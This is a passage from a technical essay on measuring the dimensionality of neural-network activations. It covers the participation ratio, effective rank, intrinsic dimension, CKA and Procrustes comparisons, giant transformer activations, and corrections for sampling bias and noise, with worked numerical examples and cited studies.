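PR and effective rank differ most when the spectrum has a heavy tail, meaning many small eigenvalues that together hold much of the variance. PR squares each eigenvalue's share of the variance, so small shares add almost nothing, whereas the entropy gives them more weight. For the list from 1 to 1/1,000 above, PR is 34 and the exponential of the entropy is about 180. If the eigenvalues fall faster, as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, PR is 2.5 and the exponential of the entropy is 5.1.

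*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with real data. It tests a claim by Jiang and colleagues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Fifteen models each wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics, and a separate model turned every answer into a vector. The measurements therefore describe the finished texts, not the activations inside the 15 models.

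Schaeffer and colleagues computed both effective rank and PR from the covariance eigenvalues, so the difference between the two measures doesn't come from using eigenvalues for one and singular values for the other. With a plain request, the pooled answers had an average effective rank of 43.7 and a PR of 13.8. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank rose by 175 percent to 120.2 and PR by 224 percent to 44.8. A reader who compared the plain-request value from a paper that used effective rank (43.7) with the poet-prompt value from a paper that used PR (44.8) would wrongly conclude that almost nothing had changed.

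Within one convention, the choice of measure mattered less, as the two ranked the six versions of the prompt in nearly the same order. Either may be adequate for tracking a single network over training if used consistently, but a change confined to the tail is more likely to show up in effective rank.

It is less clear what the extra dimensions were. Another language model sorted a sample of the answers by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant. More varied wording could have raised PR without adding ideas. The test was not conclusive, because the share of answers the model could not sort roughly doubled.

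Another difficulty is that PR doesn't depend on how widely the points are spread, since multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. PR can therefore be high even when a model's answers are very similar, as happened with metaphors for time. Most of them compared time to a river, and by average similarity each model's answers varied less on this topic than on any other. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model separately, time had the highest PR of the 12 topics, because the small differences between answers pointed in many directions.

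### Curved surfaces

Every measure in this family counts the straight directions that a set of activations occupies. Points spread evenly around a circle have a PR of 2, although the angle alone is enough to locate each point. The intrinsic dimension of a surface, whether flat or curved, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 for the circle.

Methods that estimate intrinsic dimension usually use small neighborhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. TwoNN, for example, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. If points lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the number within a distance r grows as r^d, so the second neighbor is more than x times as far away as the first with probability 1/x^d. It is more than twice as far away in half of cases on a line, a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The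 logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first is 1/d on average, so the estimate of d is one divided by that average.

TwoNN is sensitive to noise at the smallest distances. If noise scatters the points in every direction, the estimate may reflect the dimension of the noise. TwoNN can also fail when the points are evenly spaced. For example, a network trained on modular addition could represent the numbers 0 to 96 as evenly spaced points on a circle. Each point would then have two nearest neighbors at exactly the same distance, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances would be zero and the estimate would be infinite.

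Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, connect the two kinds of measure. For each point, they compute the PR of all the other points within a distance r, then average the results. When r is large enough to include every point, this average is the ordinary PR. For small r, they show with a Gaussian approximation that it agrees with the correlation dimension, which is based on how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases.

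Their example is a spiral drawn on a plane with a little noise. The scale-dependent PR is about 2 at the smallest distances because of the noise, about 1 at intermediate distances, where the points follow a line, and about 2 for the whole spiral. Each value is correct at its scale. For a network that sorts images into ten tight clusters, the ordinary PR would mostly describe the ten centers and could not exceed about 9. A change inside the clusters might appear only in the scale-dependent PR at small distances.

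Estimating dimension from small neighborhoods, as the correlation dimension does, takes a lot of data. Recanatesi and colleagues could not get a stable estimate of the correlation dimension from 50,000 points drawn from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The PR, computed from the whole cloud of points, stayed close to the correct value of ten.

The essay *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, September 2026) describes recordings of more than a hundred grid cells in rats, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. Most of the activity lay in about six linear dimensions, but a nonlinear method showed that it formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

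A simplified model accounts for both numbers. The places where a grid cell fires form a hexagonal pattern, which is roughly the sum of three waves across the floor. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so the population uses six linear dimensions equally, and its PR is 6. But the phases of all three waves depend only on the animal's position on the floor, so two coordinates are enough to specify the population's activity.

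Perich argues that neuroscientists can mislead themselves if they treat one notion of dimension as a full description of what a population of neurons computes. Debates over whether activity is "high" or "low" dimensional may be a distraction, since the same activity can be both. Perich compares this to a printed sheet of paper folded into a crane, which is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional shape. A reader has to unfold it to read the text, but the wings are visible only when it is folded. Similarly, researchers can accurately decode the rat's location from the two coordinates on the torus, but the torus's shape in the larger space matters for how other brain regions might read the signal. Perich would therefore keep the measures, and thinks it will often be appropriate to consider all of these views.

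Measuring both PR and intrinsic dimension is useful for detecting hidden reorganization because either can change alone. Suppose a layer's activations start as a round cloud in six dimensions and training gathers them onto the torus from the simplified model. The covariance matrix can stay the same, so PR and every other count in the family remain 6, while the intrinsic dimension falls from 6 to 2. Another layer might represent an angle by one sine and one cosine, which gives a PR of 2. If it adds sine and cosine pairs at four more frequencies, all with equal strength, PR rises to 10, but the activations still lie on a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

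## Internal changes that leave the dimension unchanged

Even with unlimited data and no measurement error, the participation ratio (PR) would miss many internal changes. It depends only on the relative sizes of the covariance eigenvalues, and a network can rearrange its activations considerably without changing those relative sizes. The eigenvalues can also change while the network computes exactly what it did before.

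### Rotated and relabeled activations

Write the activations as a table X with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each neuron's average. With n inputs, the covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/n. A rotation Q turns X into XQ and C into QᵀCQ. If v is a principal direction of C with eigenvalue λ, then, because QQᵀ is the identity,

(QᵀCQ)(Qᵀv) = QᵀCv = λ(Qᵀv)

The rotated cloud therefore has Qᵀv as a principal direction, with the same eigenvalue. This holds for every principal direction, so the spectrum stays the same, and so does PR and any other count that depends only on the spectrum.

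For example, suppose that 10 of a layer's 128 neurons carry uncorrelated signals of equal strength and the rest are silent. If training moves the signals to 10 other neurons, PR stays at 10 whether or not the next layer's weights move too. The output is unchanged if they do, but the next layer loses its input entirely if they don't.

PR also does not depend on which input produces which activation vector. Suppose a network maps eight inputs to the eight corners of a cube, and four of the inputs require the answer "yes". If those four lie on one face, a plane separates them from the others and a single output neuron can give the right answers, but no plane can separate them if they lie on alternate corners. A network could make progress on the task by moving from the second arrangement to the first, and its PR would be exactly 3 both before and after.

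*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a score that does respond to rotation. It measures whether different groups of neurons in a layer represent the same inputs as similar. Raju splits the layer's neurons at random into two halves, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and correlates the two rankings of those distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 random splits, and it is close to 1 when the two halves consistently give nearly the same ranking.

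To show that the score contains information the spectrum lacks, Raju generated 200 activation vectors by mixing five signals at random into 64 components and adding a little noise. Any half of the components contained all five signals, and the stability score was 0.903. Raju then rotated the vectors into their own eigenbasis, which lines up the axes with the principal directions. The five signals now lay almost entirely in a few components, so a random split divided them between the halves. Inputs that were close together in one half were no longer reliably close in the other, and the score fell to −0.008, although the spectrum had not changed.

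PR and stability also diverge in real networks. Raju compared 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the DINOv2 family had the highest PR, about 99 against an average of 52, and the lowest stability. Across all the models, higher PR tended to go with slightly lower stability.

In another experiment, Raju trained copies of one image classifier with different strengths of sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Stability rose from 0.81 to 0.87, while test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 94.9 and 95.6 percent. The experiment compared separate networks rather than checkpoints of a single one.

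A change in stability may still have no practical effect. Raju trained simple classifiers on random halves of each model's features, and the classifiers for DINOv2 on CIFAR-10 were among the most consistent, despite the low stability score. Like the inverse participation ratio, this score depends on the choice of basis, so it is informative only when individual neurons matter to the analysis.

### One direction that hides the rest

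Suppose that one direction has a variance of 900 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. Then

PR = 1,000² / (900² + 100 × 1²) = 1,000,000 / 810,100 ≈ 1.234

If the hundred small directions collapse into ten with a variance of 10 each,

PR = 1,000² / (900² + 10 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 811,000 ≈ 1.233

Nine tenths of the smaller directions have disappeared, but PR has changed by only about 0.1 percent. If the largest direction has a share s of the variance, PR cannot exceed 1/s², so a share of 90 percent limits PR to 1.235 no matter how the remaining variance is distributed. The exponential of the entropy falls further, from 2.19 to 1.74, which is enough to notice but still greatly understates the loss of directions.

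The remedy depends on where the 900 comes from. Some analyses don't subtract each neuron's average activation. If every activation vector includes the same offset of length 30, the offset adds 30² = 900 to the spectrum as if it were variance. Subtracting the averages, or centering, removes the offset, and PR shows the fall from 100 to 10. But suppose the activations shift by +30 along some direction for half of the inputs and by −30 for the other half. The average shift is zero, so the 900 is real variance and centering doesn't remove it. A researcher can instead remove that direction and compute PR on what remains, as long as they apply the same rule at every checkpoint.

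In Schaeffer and colleagues' study of varied writing, the mean direction dominated the spectrum of the text vectors before centering. Leaving the mean in lowered the PR values and made the differences harder to see, but every reworded prompt still gave a higher PR than the plain request.

Centering hides changes in the mean, which may be the changes of interest. Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026), in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, studied a training method that sends output errors to earlier layers through fixed random connections. Early in training, the activation vectors in their digit classifier became nearly parallel as the mean grew and the differences between the vectors for different inputs shrank to about a sixth of their initial size. A centered PR would miss both changes, because it ignores the mean and stays the same if all the differences shrink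 by the same factor.

The shrinkage affected learning. Reddy and colleagues froze the collapsed activations and fitted a linear classifier to them directly, which got 88.6 percent of new digits right, nearly as many as before the collapse. But when they trained the network's output layer on the same activations in small steps, it reached only 20 percent after 3,000 updates. Centering the activations made little difference, but also scaling them back up raised accuracy to 80 percent. Activations with the same PR can therefore differ greatly in how fast the next layer learns from them.

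### Giant activations in transformers

In many language models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. They usually occur on the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show what this does to the spectrum. They take the table of activation vectors for all the tokens in one text, without centering it. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the total squared length of the others, the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

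σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. If M is 99 times R, one direction accounts for at least 99 percent of the total, and PR computed from the squared singular values is at most 1.02.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, confirmed that the very low dimension of its middle layers was mostly due to the first token. When the contribution that makes that token's vector so large was removed, an entropy measure of how evenly the directions share the total stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, instead of dropping to 0.02 as it did in the intact model.

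Centering helps little here. The average over T tokens contains only 1/T of the giant vector, so subtracting the average removes about 1/T of the vector's squared length, or 1 percent in a text of 100 tokens. Leaving out the first token works better.

Centering would remove most of the same giant vector if a researcher collected only first tokens, for example from a thousand texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's representation becomes highly consistent across inputs once it has grown. The vector would therefore be nearly the same in every row, which makes it close to the mean that centering subtracts.

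Giant activations can hide other changes in a PR curve for most of training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family released for research on training. The giant activations and the low entropy appeared together at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and persisted. PR over all tokens would have dropped to nearly 1 at that point, and later changes among the other tokens could have had almost no effect on it.

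The severity varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the affected layers of such models, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance. In Llama 3 8B, no activation exceeded about 40, and it took hundreds of directions to account for as much of the variance. This seems to conflict with the giant first-token activation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the same model, but the two analyses may have included different tokens.

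*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found milder concentration across a range of models. After centering, the neuron axis with the most variance had about 9 percent of the total on average, and 17 percent in the most extreme model. A direction with 9 percent limits PR to about 123, but PR can still show large changes below that limit. If the remaining 91 percent collapsed from a hundred equal directions to ten, PR would fall from 61 to 11. Researchers should therefore report the largest direction's share alongside PR, because the same collapse would barely change PR if that direction had 90 percent of the variance.

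*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses the name "participation ratio" for a different measure, computed from each neuron's total squared activation without subtracting the mean. One neuron with a large constant output can bring this measure close to 1.

### More features than directions

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, that a network represents by a direction in its activations. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if few features are active at once. The features' directions then overlap, which researchers call superposition.

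Five features can share a plane if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1. The activation is then 1 along that feature's direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along the two neighboring directions, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU unit can subtract 0.31 from each measurement and then replace negative values with zero, which leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the other four. The next layer can therefore separate all five features, provided they are rarely active together.

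Five features arranged in a pentagon can have the same PR as two perpendicular features. If the two perpendicular features vary independently with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1. Five independent features with the same variance, arranged in a pentagon, have a total variance of 5 spread evenly over the plane, so the eigenvalues are 2.5 and 2.5. PR is 2 in both cases. A network could therefore learn three more features without changing its PR. A layer of 128 neurons also cannot have a PR above 128, even if it represents a thousand features.

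Researchers try to find the features themselves with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In principle, the number of entries in use would be a better count of features than PR, but it also depends on the shape of the activation cloud. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dead entries, which no input activates. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 96 percent of the entries were dead before the autoencoder's training began. Centering the activations reduced this to 73 percent. The paper attributes the remaining dead entries to real variance concentrated in a few directions. A dominant direction can therefore distort both PR and the count of entries in use.

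### A different dimension with the same function

PR can also change when nothing about the network's behavior does. Take two ReLU units with uncorrelated outputs, each with a variance of 1, so that PR is 2. Multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 3. Its output triples, because ReLU(3z) = 3 × ReLU(z). Then divide its outgoing weights by 3. The next layer receives exactly what it did before, so the network gives the same answer to every input. But the variances are now 9 and 1, and

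PR = (9 + 1)² / (9² + 1²) = 100 / 82 ≈ 1.22

The effect is even larger in Mehendale and Chopra's modular-addition network, which squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. Tripling a neuron's incoming weights multiplies its output by 9, and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 keeps the network's output the same. If one of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance were rescaled this way, their PR would fall from 2 to 1.02.

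Ordinary training can cause such changes. Many training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights, including its bias, have a squared length of a² and its outgoing weights b², scaling the first up by c and the second down by c makes the penalty proportional to

c²a² + b²/c²

The network's outputs do not depend on c, but the weight decay penalty is lowest when its two terms are equal. Weight decay can therefore keep rescaling units after the loss has leveled off. If different units need different adjustments, PR will drift, which could look like hidden reorganization.

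One correction is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing PR. The rescaled network then has the same PR as the original, but the result depends on the basis, and neurons that barely respond to anything count as much as the most active ones. Another option is to multiply each neuron's activations by the norm of its outgoing weight vector, which cancels the factors of 3 in the ReLU example.

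The second option is a step toward measuring what the rest of the network uses, which variance indicates poorly. In experiments on several transformers, *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) found that the effect of equally large activation changes on the model's predictions could vary by orders of magnitude with their direction.

### Comparing two checkpoints directly

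Many of these problems arise because PR summarizes each checkpoint separately. Other measures compare the activations from two checkpoints on the same inputs.

Principal angles measure how far a subspace has turned. If the columns of U and V are the k leading principal directions at two checkpoints, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the k principal angles. The angles are all zero if the two subspaces are the same and all 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. When ten signals move to ten new neurons, all ten angles are 90 degrees, even though PR stays at 10. But the angles remain zero if the cloud turns within its subspace or if inputs swap positions within the cloud. A small change can also make the angles jump if the eigenvalues just above and below the cutoff are nearly equal, because it can change which directions are among the k leading ones.

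Procrustes alignment matches the activations input by input and finds the rotation R that brings XR as close as possible to Y, the activations at the later checkpoint. The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V now come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses this method alongside PR to examine whether a transformer rotates one layer's state or adds to it to produce a later layer's state, and the method also works for checkpoints. If X and Y are first scaled so that their squared entries each sum to 1, the sum of the singular values in Σ measures the fit, and 1 is perfect. A perfect fit with an R far from the identity means the cloud has turned without changing shape.

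Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two checkpoints' tables of similarities between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. For centered activations, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. A rotation leaves the similarities alone, so it gives a CKA of 1. In Raju's demonstration, CKA was 1.000 while the stability score dropped to zero.

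The table shows the results of applying these measures to the changes above. The Procrustes column gives the fit after the best rotation, and the fourth row covers the case where the dominant direction itself stays the same.

| Change | PR | Procrustes fit | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cloud rotates | same | 1 | 1 |
| The whole cloud shrinks evenly | same | 1 | 1 |
| Many inputs trade places at random | same | low | low |
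| 100 directions become 10 beneath a dominant one | 1.234 to 1.233 | at most 0.93 | above 0.999 |
| One of two ReLU units triples, with no effect on the output | 2 to 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Procrustes best detects the hidden collapse because it uses singular values without squaring them. CKA has the same weakness as PR for the same reason, which also explains why it responded so late when Ding and colleagues deleted BERT's smaller directions. CKA can also overstate a change. When Raju deleted the largest direction from synthetic activations whose eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, CKA dropped to 0.27. By the formula, the same deletion would double PR, from about 2.5 to about 5.

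None of these measures reliably distinguishes changes in function from harmless changes. Both Procrustes and CKA change when the ReLU unit is rescaled, and Raju cites work by Davari and colleagues in which CKA changed substantially without a corresponding change in behavior. CKA has some connection to function. According to Harvey and colleagues, whom Raju also cites, it reflects how well the best linear readouts from two sets of activations agree on average over many possible tasks, but a network usually has to perform only a few of those tasks.

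### Measures tied to the task

If a researcher knows which distinctions matter for the task, measuring those may be simplest. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, trained small networks to sort eight patterns into two categories. One feature gave the right category for six of the patterns, and the other two were exceptions. They trained some networks on all eight patterns throughout. For the others, they started with only the six that followed this rule and gradually added the exceptions.

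The gradual schedule improved accuracy on the exceptions, but it raised the final PR of the eight activation vectors only from 2.27 to 2.37, and that difference does not show what the networks had learned. Rubruck and colleagues therefore projected the vectors onto two axes. The rule axis connected the two categories' average vectors for the six regular patterns. The exception axis connected the two exceptions and was adjusted to be perpendicular to the rule axis. The gradual schedule increased separation along the exception axis by 1.58 units but had no reliable effect along the rule axis. The networks had therefore learned to tell the exceptions apart, and their activations had not simply grown in every direction.

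PR was still informative in this study. Across the 207 networks, it had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the exceptions. In a second experiment, some networks first learned a task that depended on one feature, and others first learned a task that required combining two. PR was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. The axes explain a small change in PR better than PR itself does, but using them requires knowing in advance which patterns are exceptions.

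Manifold measures need only the category labels. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat the activations for each class of images as a separate cloud. They project the clouds onto random subspaces and find the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. The theory behind their method relates this number to three properties of the clouds and gives extra weight to the points that matter most for placing the boundary. One property is an effective dimension. Another, called utility, falls when a cloud shrinks in ways that don't make the classes easier to separate.

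Researchers tested whether effective dimension, utility and participation ratio (PR) could predict failures that accuracy does not reveal. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 under many settings, then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features to recognize other kinds of objects. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed widely on the new ones, and those with lower effective dimension and utility tended to do worse. PR, averaged across classes, was also a strong and consistent predictor.

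PR was also competitive in a more realistic test. Chou and colleagues took 20 published image-recognition architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights, and predicted which set would do better on nine other datasets. Effective dimension and utility together were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons where they gave a clear prediction, or 73 percent. Choosing the weights with the higher accuracy on the original task was right only 37 percent of the time. The alternatives, including PR, scored between 62 and 76 percent alone or in pairs, and some did slightly better than the main pair. The task-linked measures therefore had no clear advantage over PR, which is much easier to compute.

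All these scores look better than they are when compared with the 37 percent. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on the original task, so that rule always chose them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right about 63 percent of the time overall, and in 85 of the 126 comparisons. Effective dimension and utility gained seven correct predictions over those 85.

This study computes the PR separately for each class rather than for a whole layer. This removes the differences between class averages, which are often the largest source of variance in a trained classifier, so changes within the classes are easier to see. A higher dimension was a good sign only under certain conditions. When the new images were blurred or noisy versions of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks also have a very high dimension, but they generalize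 poorly.

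## Bias from few samples and from noise

Researchers compute the participation ratio (PR) from a table of activations with P rows, one per input, and Q columns, one per neuron. The table is nearly always a sample, since a language model can receive an unlimited number of texts and a brain recording covers a small fraction of the cells. The naive estimate, calculated by putting the table's eigenvalues into the PR formula, is usually too low, by an amount that depends on the size of the table.

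### Why the naive estimate is too low

Suppose the true cloud is round, with a variance of 1 along each of 50 directions, so its PR is 50. A sample of 100 points will by chance vary more along some directions than others, and the sample's principal directions follow those of greatest variation. The sample eigenvalues are therefore uneven even though the true ones are equal, and this unevenness lowers the sample's PR.

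*The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) reviews a theorem of Marchenko and Pastur that gives the size of the effect in large tables. If r is the number of dimensions divided by the number of points (½ here), the sample eigenvalues spread from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)², or from about 0.09 to 2.9, with a mean of 1 and a variance of r. This variance divides PR by 1 + r, so the naive estimate is 50/1.5, or about 33.

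Measures that depend on the largest eigenvalue are more biased than PR. When El Karoui and Purdom simulated 1,000 points from a Gaussian with equal variance in all 10 dimensions, the largest sample eigenvalue was 17 percent too high on average. That error would lower the stable rank from 10 to about 8.5, whereas PR would still be about 9.9.

Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law that also covers tables with only some of the neurons:

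1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

Here PR_true is the value for unlimited inputs and neurons. With P = 200, Q = 100 and PR_true = 50, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the naive estimate is about 29. This estimate is always below the smallest of P, Q and PR_true.

The law assumes that P, Q and the true PR are all large, that the inputs and neurons are independent random draws, that activation vectors have similar lengths, and that neurons have similar overall response strengths. If the lengths differ, ψP replaces P, where ψ is the effective fraction of inputs that evoke a strong response. For example, if half the inputs evoke no response and the rest evoke equally strong responses, ψ is ½ and 100 inputs count as 50. A change in ψ during training would shift the naive estimate even if the true PR stayed the same.

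Neuroscientists had already derived a related formula for recordings. In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) calculate the average estimate for a given number of neurons and trials. For independent neurons with equal variance, their result is close to 1/PR_naive = 1/P + 1/Q, with trials as the inputs. If every pair of neurons instead has the same correlation ρ, then even with unlimited trials

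1/PR = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/Q

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, PR is about 34 for 50 neurons and 50 for 100 neurons, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ² = 100. For weak correlations, PR nearly follows the law above, with 1/ρ² as the true PR.

### Comparisons between checkpoints

The 1/Q term drops out when a researcher records every neuron in a layer and wants the PR of that layer. Recording every neuron is easy in artificial networks, so the number of inputs is the main concern.

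Suppose a researcher uses 100 inputs and the true PR doubles during training, from 100 to 200. The naive estimate rises only from 50 to 67, an increase of a third. The researcher would get the same two estimates if the true PR stayed at 100 but they used 100 inputs at the first checkpoint and 200 at the second, so the estimates alone cannot show whether the true PR changed.

The table gives the naive estimate that the law predicts when all neurons are present.

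| Inputs | True PR 10 | True PR 100 | True PR 200 | True PR 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 167 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 196 | 909 |

With a fixed number of inputs, a higher true PR still gives a higher estimate on average, though the estimates differ by less than the true values do. With different numbers of inputs, the order can reverse. For example, a network with a true PR of 200 has an estimated PR of 67 from 100 inputs, which is lower than the 91 estimated from 1,000 inputs for a network with a true PR of 100.

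Mazzucato and colleagues faced this problem when they recorded three to nine neurons at a time from the taste cortex of rats. PR averaged 2.6 while the rats waited and 2.0 after a taste arrived. But the first average came from 73 to 129 trials per session and the second from only 7 to 11 trials per taste, and having fewer trials would by itself lower PR. PR also rose with the number of neurons, by about 0.26 per neuron during waiting and 0.13 after a taste. They therefore matched the number and length of the trials and included the number of neurons in the analysis. PR was still significantly lower after a taste.

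Matching removes a systematic difference between two conditions, but it does not make either estimate correct. Mazzucato and colleagues note that their formula describes the average over many datasets, and that an individual estimate can still exceed the true value.

### Averaging over distinct inputs and neurons

To see where the bias comes from, write PR in terms of the activation vectors x₁ to x_P, which are assumed here to have a mean of zero:

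PR = (average of |xᵢ|²)² / average of (xᵢ · xⱼ)² over all pairs

Take 100 vectors with a squared length of 50, pointing in random directions in a 50-dimensional space. The numerator is 50² = 2,500. The squared dot product of two different vectors is 50 on average. However, the 10,000 pairs in the denominator include 100 in which a vector meets itself, and each of these contributes 2,500. The average over all pairs is therefore

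(100 × 2,500 + 9,900 × 50) / 10,000 = 74.5

and the naive estimate is 2,500/74.5, or about 34. Without the 100 self-pairs, the average is 50 and the estimate is 2,500/50 = 50, the true value. In an unlimited sample the self-pairs would be a negligible share of the total, so leaving them out does not distort the quantity a researcher wants to know.

Chun and colleagues apply this idea throughout the formula. Each dot product is a sum over neurons, so squaring it pairs every neuron with itself. If the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population, the estimator must leave out those pairs too. The numerator contains similar repeats. Centering adds more, because each neuron's average is computed from the same inputs as the activations. Some terms then involve four inputs, and the estimator averages only over combinations in which all four differ, so it needs at least four inputs.

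A program can avoid going through the combinations one by one because the sum over distinct pairs equals the sum over all pairs minus the sum over self-pairs. Similar but longer identities exist for three or four inputs. According to Chun and colleagues, computing time grows with table size at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

Wang and Lopes (2022), in *A Bootstrap Method for Spectral Statistics in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models*, estimate the denominator from the eigenvalues alone, by taking the sum of their squares and subtracting their squared sum divided by P. In the example this gives 74.5 − 2,500/100 = 49.5, so PR is about 50.5. This method works if the activation vectors have similar lengths, as their theory assumes, but it corrects too little if a few vectors are much longer than the rest. Wang and Lopes call the quantity "stable rank", but their formula is the one for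 PR.

Even the full correction leaves a small bias. The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the numerator is always 1 and the denominator is 0.8 in half of the samples and 1.2 in the other half. The ratio of the averages is 1, but the individual ratios are 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04. Chun and colleagues calculate that this leftover bias is usually much smaller than the bias their correction removes.

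The correction also increases random error. If the true PR is 100 and there are 100 inputs, the naive estimate is about 50, and by the law an error of 1 in that estimate becomes an error of about 4 after correction. With a small sample, the corrected value is right on average but may fluctuate between checkpoints, which could look like reorganization.

### Which correction a network needs

For an artificial network, correcting for the limited sample of inputs is usually enough. The researcher can read every neuron in the layer, so the neurons are the whole population and pairing a neuron with itself is legitimate. Correcting for the neurons as well would estimate the PR of an imaginary, infinitely wide layer from which the real neurons were drawn.

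Sometimes a researcher can also use every possible input. Mehendale and Chopra's network has only 9,409 possible inputs, and using all of them gives the exact PR for that task without correction. For a random subset of a finite set like this, Chun and colleagues provide another version of the estimator, which requires the total number of inputs and of neurons.

### How the correction performed

Chun and colleagues first tested their estimator on synthetic tables with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, then varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sizes and was slightly off only when the number of inputs or neurons was very small. They also added noise to the tables, but by their description its variance was only 0.4 percent of the signal's, so the experiment mainly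 tested the correction for sample size.

They then used four sets of brain recordings made while the subjects viewed natural images: two from different visual areas of macaques, one from mice and one from humans. Nobody knows the true PR of these recordings, so they checked whether small subsets gave the same estimate as the full dataset. The fully corrected estimate changed least. Correcting only for the inputs made the estimate insensitive to the number of images but not to the number of neurons, and correcting only for the neurons did the reverse. This shows that the estimator is stable but not that it is accurate, because an estimate can be equally wrong at every sample size.

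The language-model test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Kazakh. Chun and colleagues took the 4,096-component activation vector of each sentence's last token, computed PR separately for each language, and averaged the results. In the last layer, correcting only for the sampling of neurons did no better than the naive estimate, while correcting only for the sampling of inputs did as well as correcting for both, as expected when the data include every neuron.

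They also compared layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The naive estimate was far too low but kept the overall profile, in which PR rises toward the middle layers and then falls. The corrected estimate showed finer features that the naive one hid. The law explains both results, because using the same number of sentences at every layer preserves the layers' ranking by PR but shrinks the differences between them. With 48 inputs, true values of 100 and 200 would give naive estimates of about 32 and 39.

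The correction matters most when PR is measured in small neighborhoods, as in Recanatesi and colleagues' scale-dependent version, because they contain few points. On a noisy synthetic surface, the uncorrected local PR was too low, while noise made the TwoNN estimate much too high. Chun and colleagues' local PR, corrected for both few samples and noise, approached the true dimension as the neighborhoods shrank.

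### Why noise raises PR

Random noise that affects every neuron independently adds variance in every direction. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons carries a signal in 10 directions, each with a variance of 10, and the noise has a variance of 1 in all 100. Ten eigenvalues are then 11 and the other 90 are 1, so

PR = 200² / (10 × 11² + 90 × 1²) = 40,000 / 1,300 ≈ 31

The signal alone has a PR of 10. Adding the noise triples the PR, although the noise is ten times weaker than the signal in every direction the signal uses.

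Noise raises PR and small samples lower it, so the two errors can cancel. By the law, which is rough for so few inputs, using only 15 inputs would lower the noisy PR of 31 to about 10. This would match the signal's PR by accident, and collecting more inputs would make the estimate less accurate by raising it toward 31.

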